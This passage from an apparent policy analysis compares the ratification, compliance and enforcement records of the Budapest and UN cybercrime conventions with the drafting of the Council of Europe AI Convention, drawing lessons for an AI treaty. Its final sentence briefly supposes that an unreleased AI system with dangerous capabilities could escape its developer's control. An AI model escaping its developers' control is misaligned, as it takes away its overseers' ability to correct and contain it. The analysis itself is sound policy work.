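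A high ratification threshold makes a treaty useful from its first day. Five parties make only ten pairs of states that can ask each other for evidence, while 40 parties make 780. A high threshold also stops a small group from controlling the treaty's institutions. If the UN convention had needed only five ratifications, Qatar, Azerbaijan, Viet Nam and any two others could have brought it into force and written the Conference of the States Parties' first rules among themselves.

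States that have ratified the treaty must wait for others to ratify before they can use it. Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have both ratified, but neither can yet use the treaty to request evidence from the other.

A low ratification threshold lets willing states start sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that a treaty will enter into force quickly. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications, compared with 40 for the organised crime convention, but took nearly as long. Its Second Additional Protocol and the Council of Europe AI Convention also need only five, and neither has reached that number. The amount of law each state has to change, and how much it gains by joining early, probably matter at least as much as the number of ratifications required.

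Requiring a minimum number of ratifications also doesn't determine which states join. Forty small countries could bring the UN convention into force without the United States, China or any EU member. Drafters can prevent this by naming states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44, and it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified. Naming states protects each party from being bound while a rival is not, but it also lets any named state block the treaty. This choice would be hard to avoid in a treaty limiting dangerous AI capabilities, because the treaty would achieve little without the countries where the leading developers work.

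### What slows governments down

Much of the delay comes from changing national law. States described their progress at a June 2026 meeting of the UN's crime commission, transcribed in the United Nations' *CCPCJ35* (2026). Malaysia was drafting a bill to replace its 1997 computer crime law, with new powers to obtain data and intercept it in real time. Tanzania had to update a 2015 law. Canada had a bill on legal assistance before its parliament, and Thailand was still going through its domestic procedures.

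Azerbaijan was much quicker, partly because it approved the treaty before changing its domestic law. It completed approval in February 2026 and then began amending its criminal procedure code so that courts could formally accept electronic data as evidence. This order is safer for a government that controls its parliament than for one that might later lose the vote on the new laws.

The three states that have ratified the treaty also limited their obligations under it. All three refused to let disputes go to the International Court of Justice. Qatar excluded three of the offences, as described earlier. Azerbaijan will punish illegal access only if the intruder gets past security measures and does so to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. The researcher who changed a number in a clinic's web address would probably not be punished there.

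Viet Nam declared that the treaty does not apply directly in its legal system. It will carry out the treaty through its own law, on the basis of reciprocity and of cooperation agreements with other states. Read strictly, this could mean that another party needs a further agreement with Viet Nam before receiving any help. No state has objected to any of these statements so far.

Doubts about the text also slow ratification, although some governments' doubts have eased. Canada did not sign in Hanoi, but it signed in July 2026 and called the convention balanced. Mexico and New Zealand, which had also pushed for stronger safeguards, have still not signed. Before ratifying, Switzerland plans to study how the treaty would work under Swiss law and whether to enter reservations. RAPSI reports that it also intends to keep the right to limit or refuse cooperation in individual cases.

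### The United States, the European Union and Russia

The United States sent its ambassador to the Hanoi ceremony but did not sign, and the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty". It gave the UN crime commission much the same answer in June 2026. Its delegate acknowledged that the treaty offers police useful tools for extradition and evidence, but said the United States would strongly oppose any use of it to silence dissent or harass legitimate businesses.

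The United States is much firmer on a supplementary protocol. Its delegate saw "no case for a protocol" to a treaty that had yet to enter into force. The government made the same argument in writing, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

The United States could still accede after the signing period ends, but the treaty faces considerable domestic opposition and would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

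The European Union has signed the treaty, as have 18 of its 27 members. Germany, the Netherlands, Croatia, Estonia and Lithuania all signed in 2026. Italy, Denmark, Finland, Romania, Hungary, Bulgaria, Latvia, Cyprus and Malta have not signed. According to EUbusiness, for the EU itself to join, its governments must take a further decision in the Council and the European Parliament must consent, while each member state follows its own procedure.

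No EU member has ratified the treaty. If all 18 that signed it did so, the total would rise to 21, just over half the ratifications it needs. European governments therefore have a good deal of influence over when the treaty enters into force, but they cannot bring it into force alone.

Russia, which proposed the treaty, signed it in Hanoi. In June 2026 it urged every other state to ratify, while its own ratification was still under way. It plans to attach reservations. According to Meduza, it also objects to the treaty's title and will say so in a separate statement when it ratifies.

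Russia wanted the treaty to cover a longer list of crimes. Reservations will not achieve this because they cannot add to other states' duties. Russia would need a protocol, which the parties cannot consider adopting until there are 60 of them, so it has a strong interest in other states ratifying. That makes its own delay look more like slow procedure than a loss of interest, though the government has not explained the delay.

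### The deadlock in Vienna

The Conference of the States Parties will oversee how states carry out the treaty, and it needs rules on who may attend, speak and vote. Negotiators left these rules until after the treaty's adoption. A 2024 draft of the General Assembly's resolution, published by UNODC, gave the Ad Hoc Committee up to five days in Vienna to write them. The committee met for all five days, from 26 to 30 January 2026, but failed to produce the rules.

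Delegates disagreed mainly about observers, meaning campaign groups, companies, universities and other outside organisations. The secretariat had offered two models, as Tennant reports for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime:

- An **open model** would let outside groups take part broadly. Any organisation that already had consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend automatically. The EU and other Western states favoured this model, as did Japan and some Latin American countries, including Colombia.
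- A **restrictive model** would vet applicants much more strictly. The African Group, for which Egypt spoke, supported it along with Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The hardest question was whether observers could attend subsidiary bodies, the working groups in which specialists would discuss subjects such as electronic evidence. Supporters argued that police depend on companies for data and on charities for contact with victims. Opponents replied that the Conference was a meeting of governments and that outsiders might use it to criticise particular countries. Egypt added that nobody yet knew what the working groups would do, so it was too early to promise observers access.

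Outside groups had taken part in writing the treaty, and Global Partners Digital (2026) published a joint statement asking states to continue that practice. Thirty-nine non-governmental organisations, companies and academic bodies attended the January session.

On the last day the committee discussed a compromise written by Mexico, which the chair, Brazilian ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, took over as a chair's proposal. A machine-made United Nations transcript records the debate. Under the proposal, groups with consultative status could attend and others could apply, with the Conference settling any objection from a state. Observers could attend the working groups' public meetings but not their private ones. They could speak, but not "name and shame" a country.

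Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and several Latin American states accepted the compromise as a basis for agreement, though not all of them liked it. Australia, for example, was uneasy about limiting what observers could say.

The African Group accepted the ban on naming and shaming but wanted the Conference to decide, each time it created a working group, whether observers could attend. The Arab Group agreed. Russia wanted only the Conference's main meetings to be open by default. It also rejected any vote on a state's objection to an organisation. Without a vote, one government might have been able to keep a group out. China thought the text would create legal uncertainty.

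Saboia's final version made further concessions to the critics. It required observers to get approval for each session of the Conference, dropped the reference to the voting rule, and no longer made working groups open by default. But it still mentioned working groups as meetings that observers might attend, and Egypt rejected it on behalf of the African Group.

By then the two sides disagreed over only a few words. Saboia had ruled out a vote, so one group's refusal was enough to block the compromise. The same committee had outvoted Iran seven times in August 2024. Voting again might have produced a set of rules, but the losing side could have reopened the argument at the Conference, which must adopt the rules itself. The African Group has 54 members, more than the number of ratifications the treaty needs, so outvoting it could also have slowed entry into force.

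According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Saboia told delegates that cybercriminals were "cheering" and wondered who would want to ratify a convention whose supporters could not settle such a solvable issue.

The failure was less unusual than it sounded. Delegates were still finalising the rules for the organised crime convention, in the United Nations' *Revised draft rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties* (2004), more than four months after that convention entered into force. The equivalent text for the corruption convention, the United Nations' *Draft rules of procedure for the Conference of the States Parties* (2005), dates from three weeks before entry into force. The cybercrime convention can take effect without agreed rules, and at the current rate of ratification delegates have plenty of time to write them.

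Governments kept talking informally through 2026, but the rules on observers were still unsettled in late November, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The disputed points included how long an observer's accreditation should last, when observers could speak and whether they could refer to particular countries.

The committee meets next in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027. It has to return to the rules and is also due to begin work on the protocol, for which several governments have already proposed new offences. Tennant expected the protocol to wait until the rules were finished. That order would give states that want a protocol a reason to compromise on observers, which they would lose if the committee took up both at once. The protocol might then also use up most of the ten working days.

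### Too little money

Shortly before the committee approved the treaty in August 2024, the UN secretariat estimated that the accompanying resolution would cost $2.8 million for 2025 and between $4.9 million and $6 million a year after that, according to Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024).

These are small sums for governments, but many had not paid their UN contributions. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General warned of the organisation's "imminent financial collapse". The budget for that month's session in Vienna could not cover a full week of interpretation, and Viet Nam paid the rest, according to Tennant.

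The shortage also slows ratification, because poorer states need help with their laws. Tanzania told the crime commission that it was updating its legislation and asked for technical assistance. UNODC has produced a compendium for governments preparing to ratify and has started a guide to drafting the necessary laws. Its cybercrime chief said that the General Assembly had approved new posts, but that shortages across the UN had limited how quickly this support could grow. Britain cited the same shortage in arguing against a protocol, on the grounds that officials drafting new law cannot also implement the existing convention.

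Funding also affects the dispute over observers. The organised crime convention has a system for reviewing whether states carry it out, with working groups for governments only and separate "constructive dialogues" that observers can join. Tennant thinks the system has failed, largely because it excludes outside groups from the working groups. It also requires two sets of meetings. The UN has withdrawn funding for in-person dialogues, so they have moved online and observers have lost much of their access.

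Tennant's organisation is one of the groups that want to be admitted, so it has a stake in this explanation. Lack of money may also account for some of the failure. The argument about cost is sound either way, because a cybercrime secretariat that cannot pay for a week of interpretation should not plan to hold every discussion twice.

### Signs of stalling, and what negotiators could have settled

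The UN convention already has several features that a drafter should treat as early warnings in any new treaty:

- Signatures keep rising while ratifications stop.
- The treaty's main sponsor has not ratified it.
- The first states to join exclude parts of the treaty or make their cooperation conditional.
- Governments start negotiating an addition before the original is in force.
- The institutions depend on one willing state to pay for basic services.

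None of these problems alone would make the treaty fail, and a treaty can recover from a slow start. The end of 2027 will be a better test, because the states that signed in Hanoi will have had about two years to change their laws. If fewer than ten states have ratified by then, slow parliaments will no longer be a convincing explanation for the delay.

Negotiators could have prevented some of the trouble. They knew observers would be a problem, because states were already arguing in July 2024 over the role of non-governmental groups in reviewing the treaty, according to Digital Watch. They could have written a default into the text, such as applying the Ad Hoc Committee's own practice on observers until the Conference replaced it. States could then not have kept observers out by blocking a decision. The committee could also have agreed in advance to settle the rules by a two-thirds vote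 if consensus failed.

The General Assembly could have delayed talks on the protocol until the convention was in force, so that states could first find out what the convention lacked. It could also have secured money for the legislative guide early enough for governments to have it when they signed.

Each of these additions would have given delegates more to dispute in August 2024. Russia and its allies, for example, might not have accepted the short list of crimes without an early date for the protocol. The committee reached agreement partly by postponing disputes, which caused some of the present delay.

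States could apply all or part of an AI treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention allows them to agree to this, though the UN convention does not use the option. Governments could start with duties that need little or no new legislation, such as naming a contact point or reporting serious incidents, while their parliaments consider the rest. Because AI changes quickly, provisional application may be more useful than a lower ratification threshold.

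## Getting states to keep their commitments

Nobody can simply order states to keep their treaty commitments, so compliance depends largely on what they promised. States are more likely to keep a promise to police criminals, which most of them want to do anyway, than a promise to limit their own hacking, which they value and carry out in secret. They have agreed to binding rules on crime, but the rules on their own conduct are mostly voluntary.

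### What the Budapest Convention changed

The convention's most visible effect is on national law. By December 2025 the Council of Europe counted 134 states, or 69% of the UN's members, whose laws largely covered the convention's offences. Only 97 states had joined, signed or been invited to join, so at least 37 had similar offences without any formal tie to the treaty. The count is rough, and the Council is assessing the influence of its own treaty. Some states would have passed such laws anyway. The link is clear in other cases, such as Kiribati, which began its reform in December 2020 with the Council's help, passed a law in July 2022 and joined the convention in June 2024.

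New laws don't necessarily reduce crime. The best evidence that the convention did comes from Hui, Kim and Wang's *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2017). They studied denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a computer with so much traffic that it stops working. Their data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. For each country and day, they measured the number of computers under attack relative to the number connected to the internet.

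Countries brought the convention into force at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in countries where it was in force with changes in those where it was not. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, daily worldwide swings and each country's own trend, as well as income, internet use and the quality of government. They also allowed for national cybercrime laws, because countries often change their laws when they join. Of the 106 countries, 20 had both ratified the convention and passed relevant laws in the years studied, and 46 had passed laws without ratifying.

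The researchers estimate that enforcing the convention cut attacks by at least 11.8%. Hui's university, HKUST (2017), equates this to 96 fewer victims per country per day. Attacks fell by as much as 68.7% in countries that joined without reservations, but did not fall in the 12 of the 23 member countries that had made reservations. Attacks were more common in countries that had reserved the right to refuse to preserve data for foreign police.

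That makes sense if attackers worry about police abroad securing evidence before it disappears. The researchers also collected posts from a hackers' forum, where some people advised routing attacks through a country that would not hand over records, while others thought nobody ever got caught. Another possible explanation is that governments that hold back on cooperation are also less interested in cybercrime generally. With only 23 member countries, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

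The estimated effect also changed over time. The percentages below convert the logarithmic estimates that Hui and colleagues report.

| Year | Change in victims linked to enforcing the convention |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 28% more |
| 2005 | 4% more (not statistically significant) |
| 2006 | 23% fewer |
| 2007 | 22% fewer |
| 2008 | 34% fewer |

The convention entered into force only in July 2004, so the first figure reflects a few countries over a few months. The later growth fits a treaty that becomes more useful as more countries join and police learn to use it. In a separate test, the researchers found a fall of about 44% when they compared countries that began enforcing the convention in 2006 with countries that had not done so by 2008. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. None of the controls directly measures spending on cyber defence, which may have risen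 around the time governments joined.

A bigger problem with these figures is that some attackers seem to have switched to targets in countries outside the convention. Suppose a member and a non-member each suffer 100 attacks, and then ten of the member's attacks move to the non-member. The member now suffers 18% fewer attacks than the non-member (90 compared with 110), although the total is the same. So the study is good evidence that joining protects a country, but much weaker evidence that the convention reduced attacks worldwide. The university's summary calls the overall deterrent effect "ambiguous at best" if only some countries take part.

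*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, found that joining the convention reduced attacks originating from a country by about 16% to 25%, based on data from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007. This measure is closer to what the convention requires, since each party promises to police people on its own territory. But the origin of an attack is hard to establish. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) relied on a survey of experts because criminals hide their locations too well for technical data to be reliable.

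Later research has mostly tested national laws. *Banking system stability* (Cumming, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that countries had fewer cyber incidents, and smaller losses from them, after passing a cybercrime law. Banks, the paper's main subject, also became more stable, especially in countries with more extradition treaties and a stronger rule of law. The finding on incidents is less secure because it rests on a simpler comparison, while the effect on banks was tested more thoroughly. The paper also found that the 132 countries it examined usually passed their laws because of international commitments, regional agreements or major attacks. This suggests that a treaty could reduce cybercrime by prompting countries to pass such laws, though the paper did not test the Budapest Convention itself.

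Police also have to keep using their powers. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post by Cambridge researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes what happened when police shut down websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The researchers doubt that police can eliminate these services and recommend repeated takedowns to keep the market unstable.

This evidence is too old to settle how the convention works with 84 parties or how it affects ransomware and fraud. It does suggest that a crime treaty can protect the countries that join it and cooperate fully. In a treaty on AI misuse, reservations on cooperation would probably do more damage than reservations on the definitions of crimes.

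### When a state shelters the attackers

A request for legal assistance helps only if the government receiving it wants the criminal caught, and Russia's often does not. Just Security describes three arrangements between the Russian state and cybercriminals. Russia's security services run their own hacking units, and they also use outside criminals, which makes it easier to deny involvement. The authorities leave other gangs alone as long as they attack targets abroad and do not harm the government's interests. The article links most major ransomware groups to Russia and lists the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, among their crimes.

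The article is a polemic, and outsiders can't easily tell which gangs take orders and which are merely protected. But several governments, including those of Estonia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, have officially attributed attacks to specific Russian state bodies.

Estonia's experience shows how little a legal duty to cooperate may achieve. In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, denial-of-service attacks hit Estonian government, bank and news websites. Estonia asked Russia for help under their existing legal assistance treaty, but Russia refused, saying the treaty did not cover the steps Estonia had requested. The UN Cybercrime Convention would make that excuse harder to use, but it would still let Russia refuse in order to protect its security or other essential interests.

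Governments may also shelter criminals for money. In *Should We Celebrate the UN Convention against Cybercrime?*, McAdam, who advises governments on organised crime, points to compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals force hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. McAdam says that some states promising to fight cybercrime also enable this industry and profit from it. The UN convention on organised crime already obliges nearly every government to act against such groups. McAdam concludes from more than two decades of that convention that states can pass the required laws without doing much about the crimes.

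A treaty on AI misuse would have the same weakness. A gang that uses AI to run scams from a protected compound has little to fear from a new offence in the local criminal code. Other countries could act within their own borders, for example by ordering AI companies to close the gang's accounts or banks to block its payments, but they could do that without the host government signing the treaty.

### Peer review

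Peer review is the mildest way to press a government to comply. States examine one another's laws and practice, then publish or discuss what they find. According to the Council of Europe's *The convention on cybercrime*, the Cybercrime Convention Committee does this for the Budapest Convention and adopts guidance on how to interpret the treaty. The committee's 2014 review of legal assistance openly and clearly described delays, but many governments did not provide the staff to fix them, and EU judges and prosecutors were still complaining about them ten years later.

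The UN's record is worse. Under the organised crime convention, each state assesses itself and other states then review the assessment. By September 2025, states had completed only 1% of the reviews, according to McAdam, who blames a lack of capacity and commitment. Article 57 of the UN Cybercrime Convention also provides for periodic reviews, but leaves the method to the Conference of the States Parties, which has not yet met.

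Peer review works best on a government that is willing to comply but disorganised. It puts little pressure on a government like Russia's, although a published review could at least record a refusal to cooperate. If the drafters of an AI treaty want reviews to matter, they should probably fund a small permanent staff to conduct them and set deadlines that do not depend on other governments finding the time.

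### Could other states take Russia to court?

The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states, but only if both have accepted its authority. A state can accept in advance by joining a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that Russia, by sponsoring such a treaty, may have created a way for other states to sue it.

Under Article 63, the two states first try to settle their dispute by negotiation. If that fails, either can ask for arbitration by a panel chosen for the case. If they have not agreed on how to organise the arbitration after six months, either can take the dispute to the court. The Budapest Convention also allows disputes to go to the court, but only if the states concerned agree.

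The article in Just Security identifies several duties that Russia might breach. The most promising one to litigate is in article 37 of the treaty. A state that refuses to extradite a suspect solely because he is its citizen must submit the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing citizens, so this duty could arise often. A case about withheld evidence would be harder to win because the treaty gives states many grounds for refusing to share it.

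The legal argument is sound, but no state can use it until the treaty enters into force and Russia ratifies it without opting out of the court's jurisdiction. The state bringing the case must also be a party that has not opted out, and all three states that have ratified so far have opted out. Just Security notes that Russia did not opt out when it joined the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption. Its planned reservations to the cybercrime treaty could still include an opt-out.

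Ukraine tried something similar in 2017, when it sued Russia under a treaty against the financing of terrorism, over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. In January 2024, the International Court of Justice found that Russia had failed to investigate people whom Ukraine suspected of financing terrorism, and rejected Ukraine's other claims under that treaty. If the cybercrime treaty entered into force in 2029 and a case filed that year took as long, the judgment would come in 2036. Only the UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, and Russia has a veto there.

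A ruling would still give other governments an authoritative finding to cite when they impose sanctions or deny Russia's requests for help, though it would be unlikely to put any hackers in prison. Drafters of an AI agreement could shorten the process of getting a ruling by giving the court jurisdiction without an opt-out, but fewer governments would then join.

### Russia's proposed treaty and the norms that took its place

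The cybercrime treaties barely address hacking by governments. According to Pavlova and colleagues, Russia has sought a separate treaty on that subject since 1998, when it first raised the matter in the UN General Assembly. Russia calls the subject "international information security", a phrase that covers both the safety of networks and the control of information that a government considers harmful.

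Russia's proposals use that second meaning throughout. Just Security reports that a concept its foreign ministry published in September 2011 covered the "unauthorized dissemination of information" as well as military conflict and terrorism. Russia made proposals with China in 2011 and with members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, in 2015. It submitted a draft convention in May 2023 with the support of Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, and circulated an updated concept in December 2024.

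Russia and its neighbours do have one binding agreement of this type. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states agreed to counter threats including information that distorts how people see a country's political system. Like-minded governments can therefore make a treaty on information security, but this one was partly about protecting governments from criticism.

Most UN members opposed a global version. They argued that international law already applied to states' conduct online, and that a new treaty might cast doubt on existing ones such as the Geneva Conventions, which protect people in war. They also feared it would threaten free expression. Russia's plan would have ruled out "unsubstantiated" accusations about who was behind an attack, especially as grounds for sanctions. Much of the evidence for such accusations comes from intelligence agencies, which rarely publish it in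 full, so an accused government could nearly always call it insufficient.

States developed voluntary norms instead. According to Pavlova and colleagues, they did this in the UN's groups of governmental experts, small committees that work by consensus. The first group, in 2004–05, deadlocked. In the second, the United States tried to derail the treaty by joining Russia in proposing non-binding norms of responsible behaviour. The groups that reported in 2013 and 2015 developed these norms and agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace. Under one of the 2015 norms, states should not breach international law by damaging another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid.

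The discussion later moved to working groups open to every UN member. The second ran from 2021 to 2025. Lopez Conte (2026) describes it in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The group's members agreed by consensus to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, so that states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years. UNIDIR (2026) calls the new body a forum for "State-led discussions". Russia would still need a General Assembly resolution to start negotiating a treaty.

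The Global Mechanism held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates discussed threats, norms, international law, help for poorer countries, and a directory of officials whom states can contact about an incident. Smaller thematic groups are to discuss the details.

An organisational session in March had gone less smoothly. Russia tried to reopen what states had agreed about outside groups' participation and complicated the choice of officials to lead the thematic groups. The chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, appointed these officials on her own authority, as the founding agreement allowed.

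### How good were the arguments against a treaty?

Some objections to Russia's treaty concern its content, above all the control of information. Others would apply to almost any treaty on a fast-moving technology. Governments are likely to raise these general objections again over AI, so they are worth checking against the cybercrime record.

One argument is that states cannot ban "cyber weapons" as they might ban a type of missile, because security testers lawfully use the same programs as attackers. This is a good argument against banning tools, but a poor one against rules on conduct, which both the cybercrime treaties and the voluntary norms contain.

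Compliance with a rule on conduct can also be hard to verify. A state that finds foreign intruders in its power grid may be unable to tell whether they are spying or preparing to cut off the electricity. Most governments spy and would not agree to stop, so a treaty would have to distinguish the two by their effects. The victim might then be unable to prove a breach until the intruders had cut off the power.

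The Budapest Convention is good evidence against another of the opponents' arguments, that technology moves too fast for treaties. UN negotiators reused most of its offences 23 years later, and its gaps, such as the one for deepfakes, come mostly from narrow definitions. The Budapest parties can also update their reading of the text through guidance, which nobody has to ratify. The argument is stronger against a treaty that lists particular tools or sets technical limits, but drafters can put those details in an annex that is easier to amend.

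A related objection was that states needed more experience before they could make binding rules, since cybercrime negotiators had decades of it while practice on state hacking was new. This objection was reasonable in 1998 but is weaker now. The Budapest Convention came 12 years after the Council of Europe's first non-binding recommendation on computer crime, and the UN's 2015 norms are already 11 years old. States have had time to gain experience, though many have not used it to work out their legal views. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, that have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace.

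The most serious objection to a binding treaty is that others would cheat. Pavlova and colleagues suspect that Russia expected Western states to obey a ban on cyber weapons while it ignored the ban and caught up, and Russia's conduct makes that easy to believe. But a government can ignore a voluntary norm at least as easily as a treaty, so the risk of cheating is not by itself a reason to prefer norms. The danger depends on how much an honest party loses before it can discover a breach and respond. A state that gave up some of its cyber operations might never be able to prove that a rival had not done the same.

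Both sides also had selfish reasons for their positions. Pavlova and colleagues observe that major powers with offensive capabilities have little interest in restricting those capabilities, whatever they say in public. China called Russia's concept a good foundation for new law, but insisted that the working group's final report drop a paragraph suggesting states were responsible for proxies operating from their territory. American officials could warn about Russian cheating and also be glad to keep their own options open.

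The arguments about dual use and speed mostly concern how to draft a treaty, but the risk that other parties will cheat is a reason not to sign one. That risk exists wherever a party cannot see what the others are doing, so proposals to limit AI capabilities depend heavily on verification.

### What binding and voluntary rules have achieved

The voluntary norms won agreement among the United States, Russia and China, which Russia's treaty never did. They also give governments a common standard to cite when they accuse one another, and practical arrangements such as the contact directory. States got these without changing their laws or winning votes in parliament.

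There is much less evidence that the norms have restrained anyone. The expert group's July 2015 report included the norm on critical infrastructure, and the group's Russian expert joined the consensus. That December, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine. Just Security attributes the attack to Russia, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. One violation does not prove that the norm is useless, since it may have discouraged other attacks. But no study has measured the norms' effect as Hui and colleagues measured the Budapest Convention's. The Stimson Center (2026), an American think tank, concludes that deterrence, governance and law enforcement have all struggled to control malicious cyber activity, partly because the tools are so widely available.

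A rule's legal status does not settle whether states will follow it. The Budapest Convention's members had an easier commitment to keep, because they wanted to catch the people it targets. Governments also break binding rules when enough is at stake, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in violation of the UN Charter. Pavlova and colleagues reasonably conclude that accountability for violations matters more than whether a rule is legally binding.

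Binding rules have practical advantages among states that want to cooperate. A prosecutor can cite a treaty in a formal request, and a court can order a company to hand over data under the law that implements the treaty. A voluntary norm gives officials no such power. This is a strong reason to prefer a treaty for cooperation against AI misuse, even though ratification is slow.

The best place to start restraining governments may be a duty that other states can observe being met, such as acting against attacks launched from a state's territory once another state has reported them. The 2015 norms already ask states not to knowingly let others use their territory for such attacks. A binding version could set deadlines for replying and for disconnecting the computers involved. The victim would have to prove only that it had sent a report and that the traffic had continued, not who ordered the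 attack. A government that shelters hackers could still claim that it had investigated and found nothing, but it would have to explain why the attacks were still coming from the same computers. If someone used an AI system hosted in one state to attack another state's networks, an equivalent rule could require the host state to respond once the victim reported it.

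## How the first AI treaty was agreed and what it left out

The Council of Europe approached AI much as it had approached cybercrime, by writing a treaty among like-minded states that others could join later. Its AI Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Negotiations took about two years, compared with four for the Budapest Convention and five for the UN cybercrime convention, but the negotiators agreed on much less.

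The fullest account of the talks is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), written for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. It draws on only seven interviews, including with a government negotiator, a European Commission official and a campaigner, so what it reports about governments' motives is less certain than what they agreed.

### The talks of 2022 to 2024

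The Council of Europe's foreign ministers made AI a priority in July 2019. A preparatory committee studied the options and recommended a new binding treaty. A second committee, which would negotiate the treaty, held its first full meeting in April 2022.

Not much happened in the first year. The Commission, which negotiated for the European Union, deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. The EU was still working on its AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, and Commission officials did not want the treaty to conflict with it. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023, and the committee finished in March 2024.

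The Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote. Another 11 states took part as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024): the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries. China and India were absent, as was every African country. The Council had expelled Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

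The United States had no vote, but Hoxtell found that it dominated the talks along with the Commission. Because many governments wanted the United States to join, its objections carried more weight than a vote would have.

### Loose duties in exchange for more signatories

Negotiators had to choose between precise duties and a text that more states would sign. Germany, France, Spain, several other EU countries and the Commission preferred wide membership. They gave up little because the AI Act would bind them anyway, and complying with it would also satisfy the treaty.

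The United States wanted a flexible treaty because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and American negotiators could not promise more than existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. Companies were also content, since they expected general principles to create no new duties for them. Far fewer company representatives attended the talks once a full draft appeared in July 2023.

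Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted outright bans on some uses of AI, along with independent oversight. They warned that the treaty would otherwise become a declaration of principles. The groups had no vote, and nearly every government with a vote had a reason to prefer looser wording.

The cybercrime record casts some doubt on this trade. The Budapest Convention has 84 parties even though its duties are fairly precise, and it allows for national differences through optional conditions and reservations. The AI Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, but its duties are so flexible that few governments would need another.

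### Companies and national security

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to apply to companies by default but let each state opt out. It argued that an AI system could threaten people's rights whether a ministry or a business used it.

The United States would accept binding rules only for government bodies and their contractors, the limit of the Biden administration's legal powers. It wanted other companies left out unless a state chose to include them. Under the EU's version, the United States would have had to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

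The result is closer to the American position. Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires a state to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must also declare how it will do this, a requirement the Commission secured.

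The treaty does not exempt companies completely, and a state that ignored companies would be in breach. But the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could probably comply by promoting an industry code. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that states' unclear duty regarding companies makes the law less predictable in the private sector, which does much of the building and deploying of AI.

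The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security more widely. American officials argued that states which respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. They also thought that covering security would keep out governments such as China's unless those governments accepted limits on their own agencies. The second argument was weaker because the parties could keep such governments out anyway. Although Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state, a country that did not help negotiate it needs an invitation that any party can block, as under the Budapest Convention.

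The Commission could not agree to cover security because EU governments had given it no mandate to do so. They regard security as their own responsibility and had insisted on exempting it from the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way. A party therefore need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption. The explanatory report gives a narrower interpretation, under which the treaty still covers ordinary police work, as well as the civilian use of systems that also have security uses. But no international body checks whether a government's claim about security is genuine.

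National defence is outside the treaty altogether, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work.

The EU and the United States could in theory have made a trade, with one accepting rules for companies and the other accepting rules for security agencies. Instead, each kept its own exemption. Neither delegation had the authority to concede, which is a strong position in talks that depend on consensus. Anyone drafting another AI agreement should find out early what the main delegations have no power to accept.

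### Research and the closed drafting group

Campaigners also wanted duties to begin when developers design a system, with compulsory assessments of high-risk projects at that stage. Most officials feared that this would hold back research and argued that the risks to people's rights arise when someone uses the system.

The treaty exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is released, its earlier design and development should in principle comply with the treaty too. Parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that emerge in research.

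Hoxtell treats this as a minor dispute. That is fair for software that decides who gets a loan, because it harms nobody until a bank uses it. The exemption matters much more for systems with dangerous capabilities, since an unreleased system could escape its developer's control or someone could steal it.

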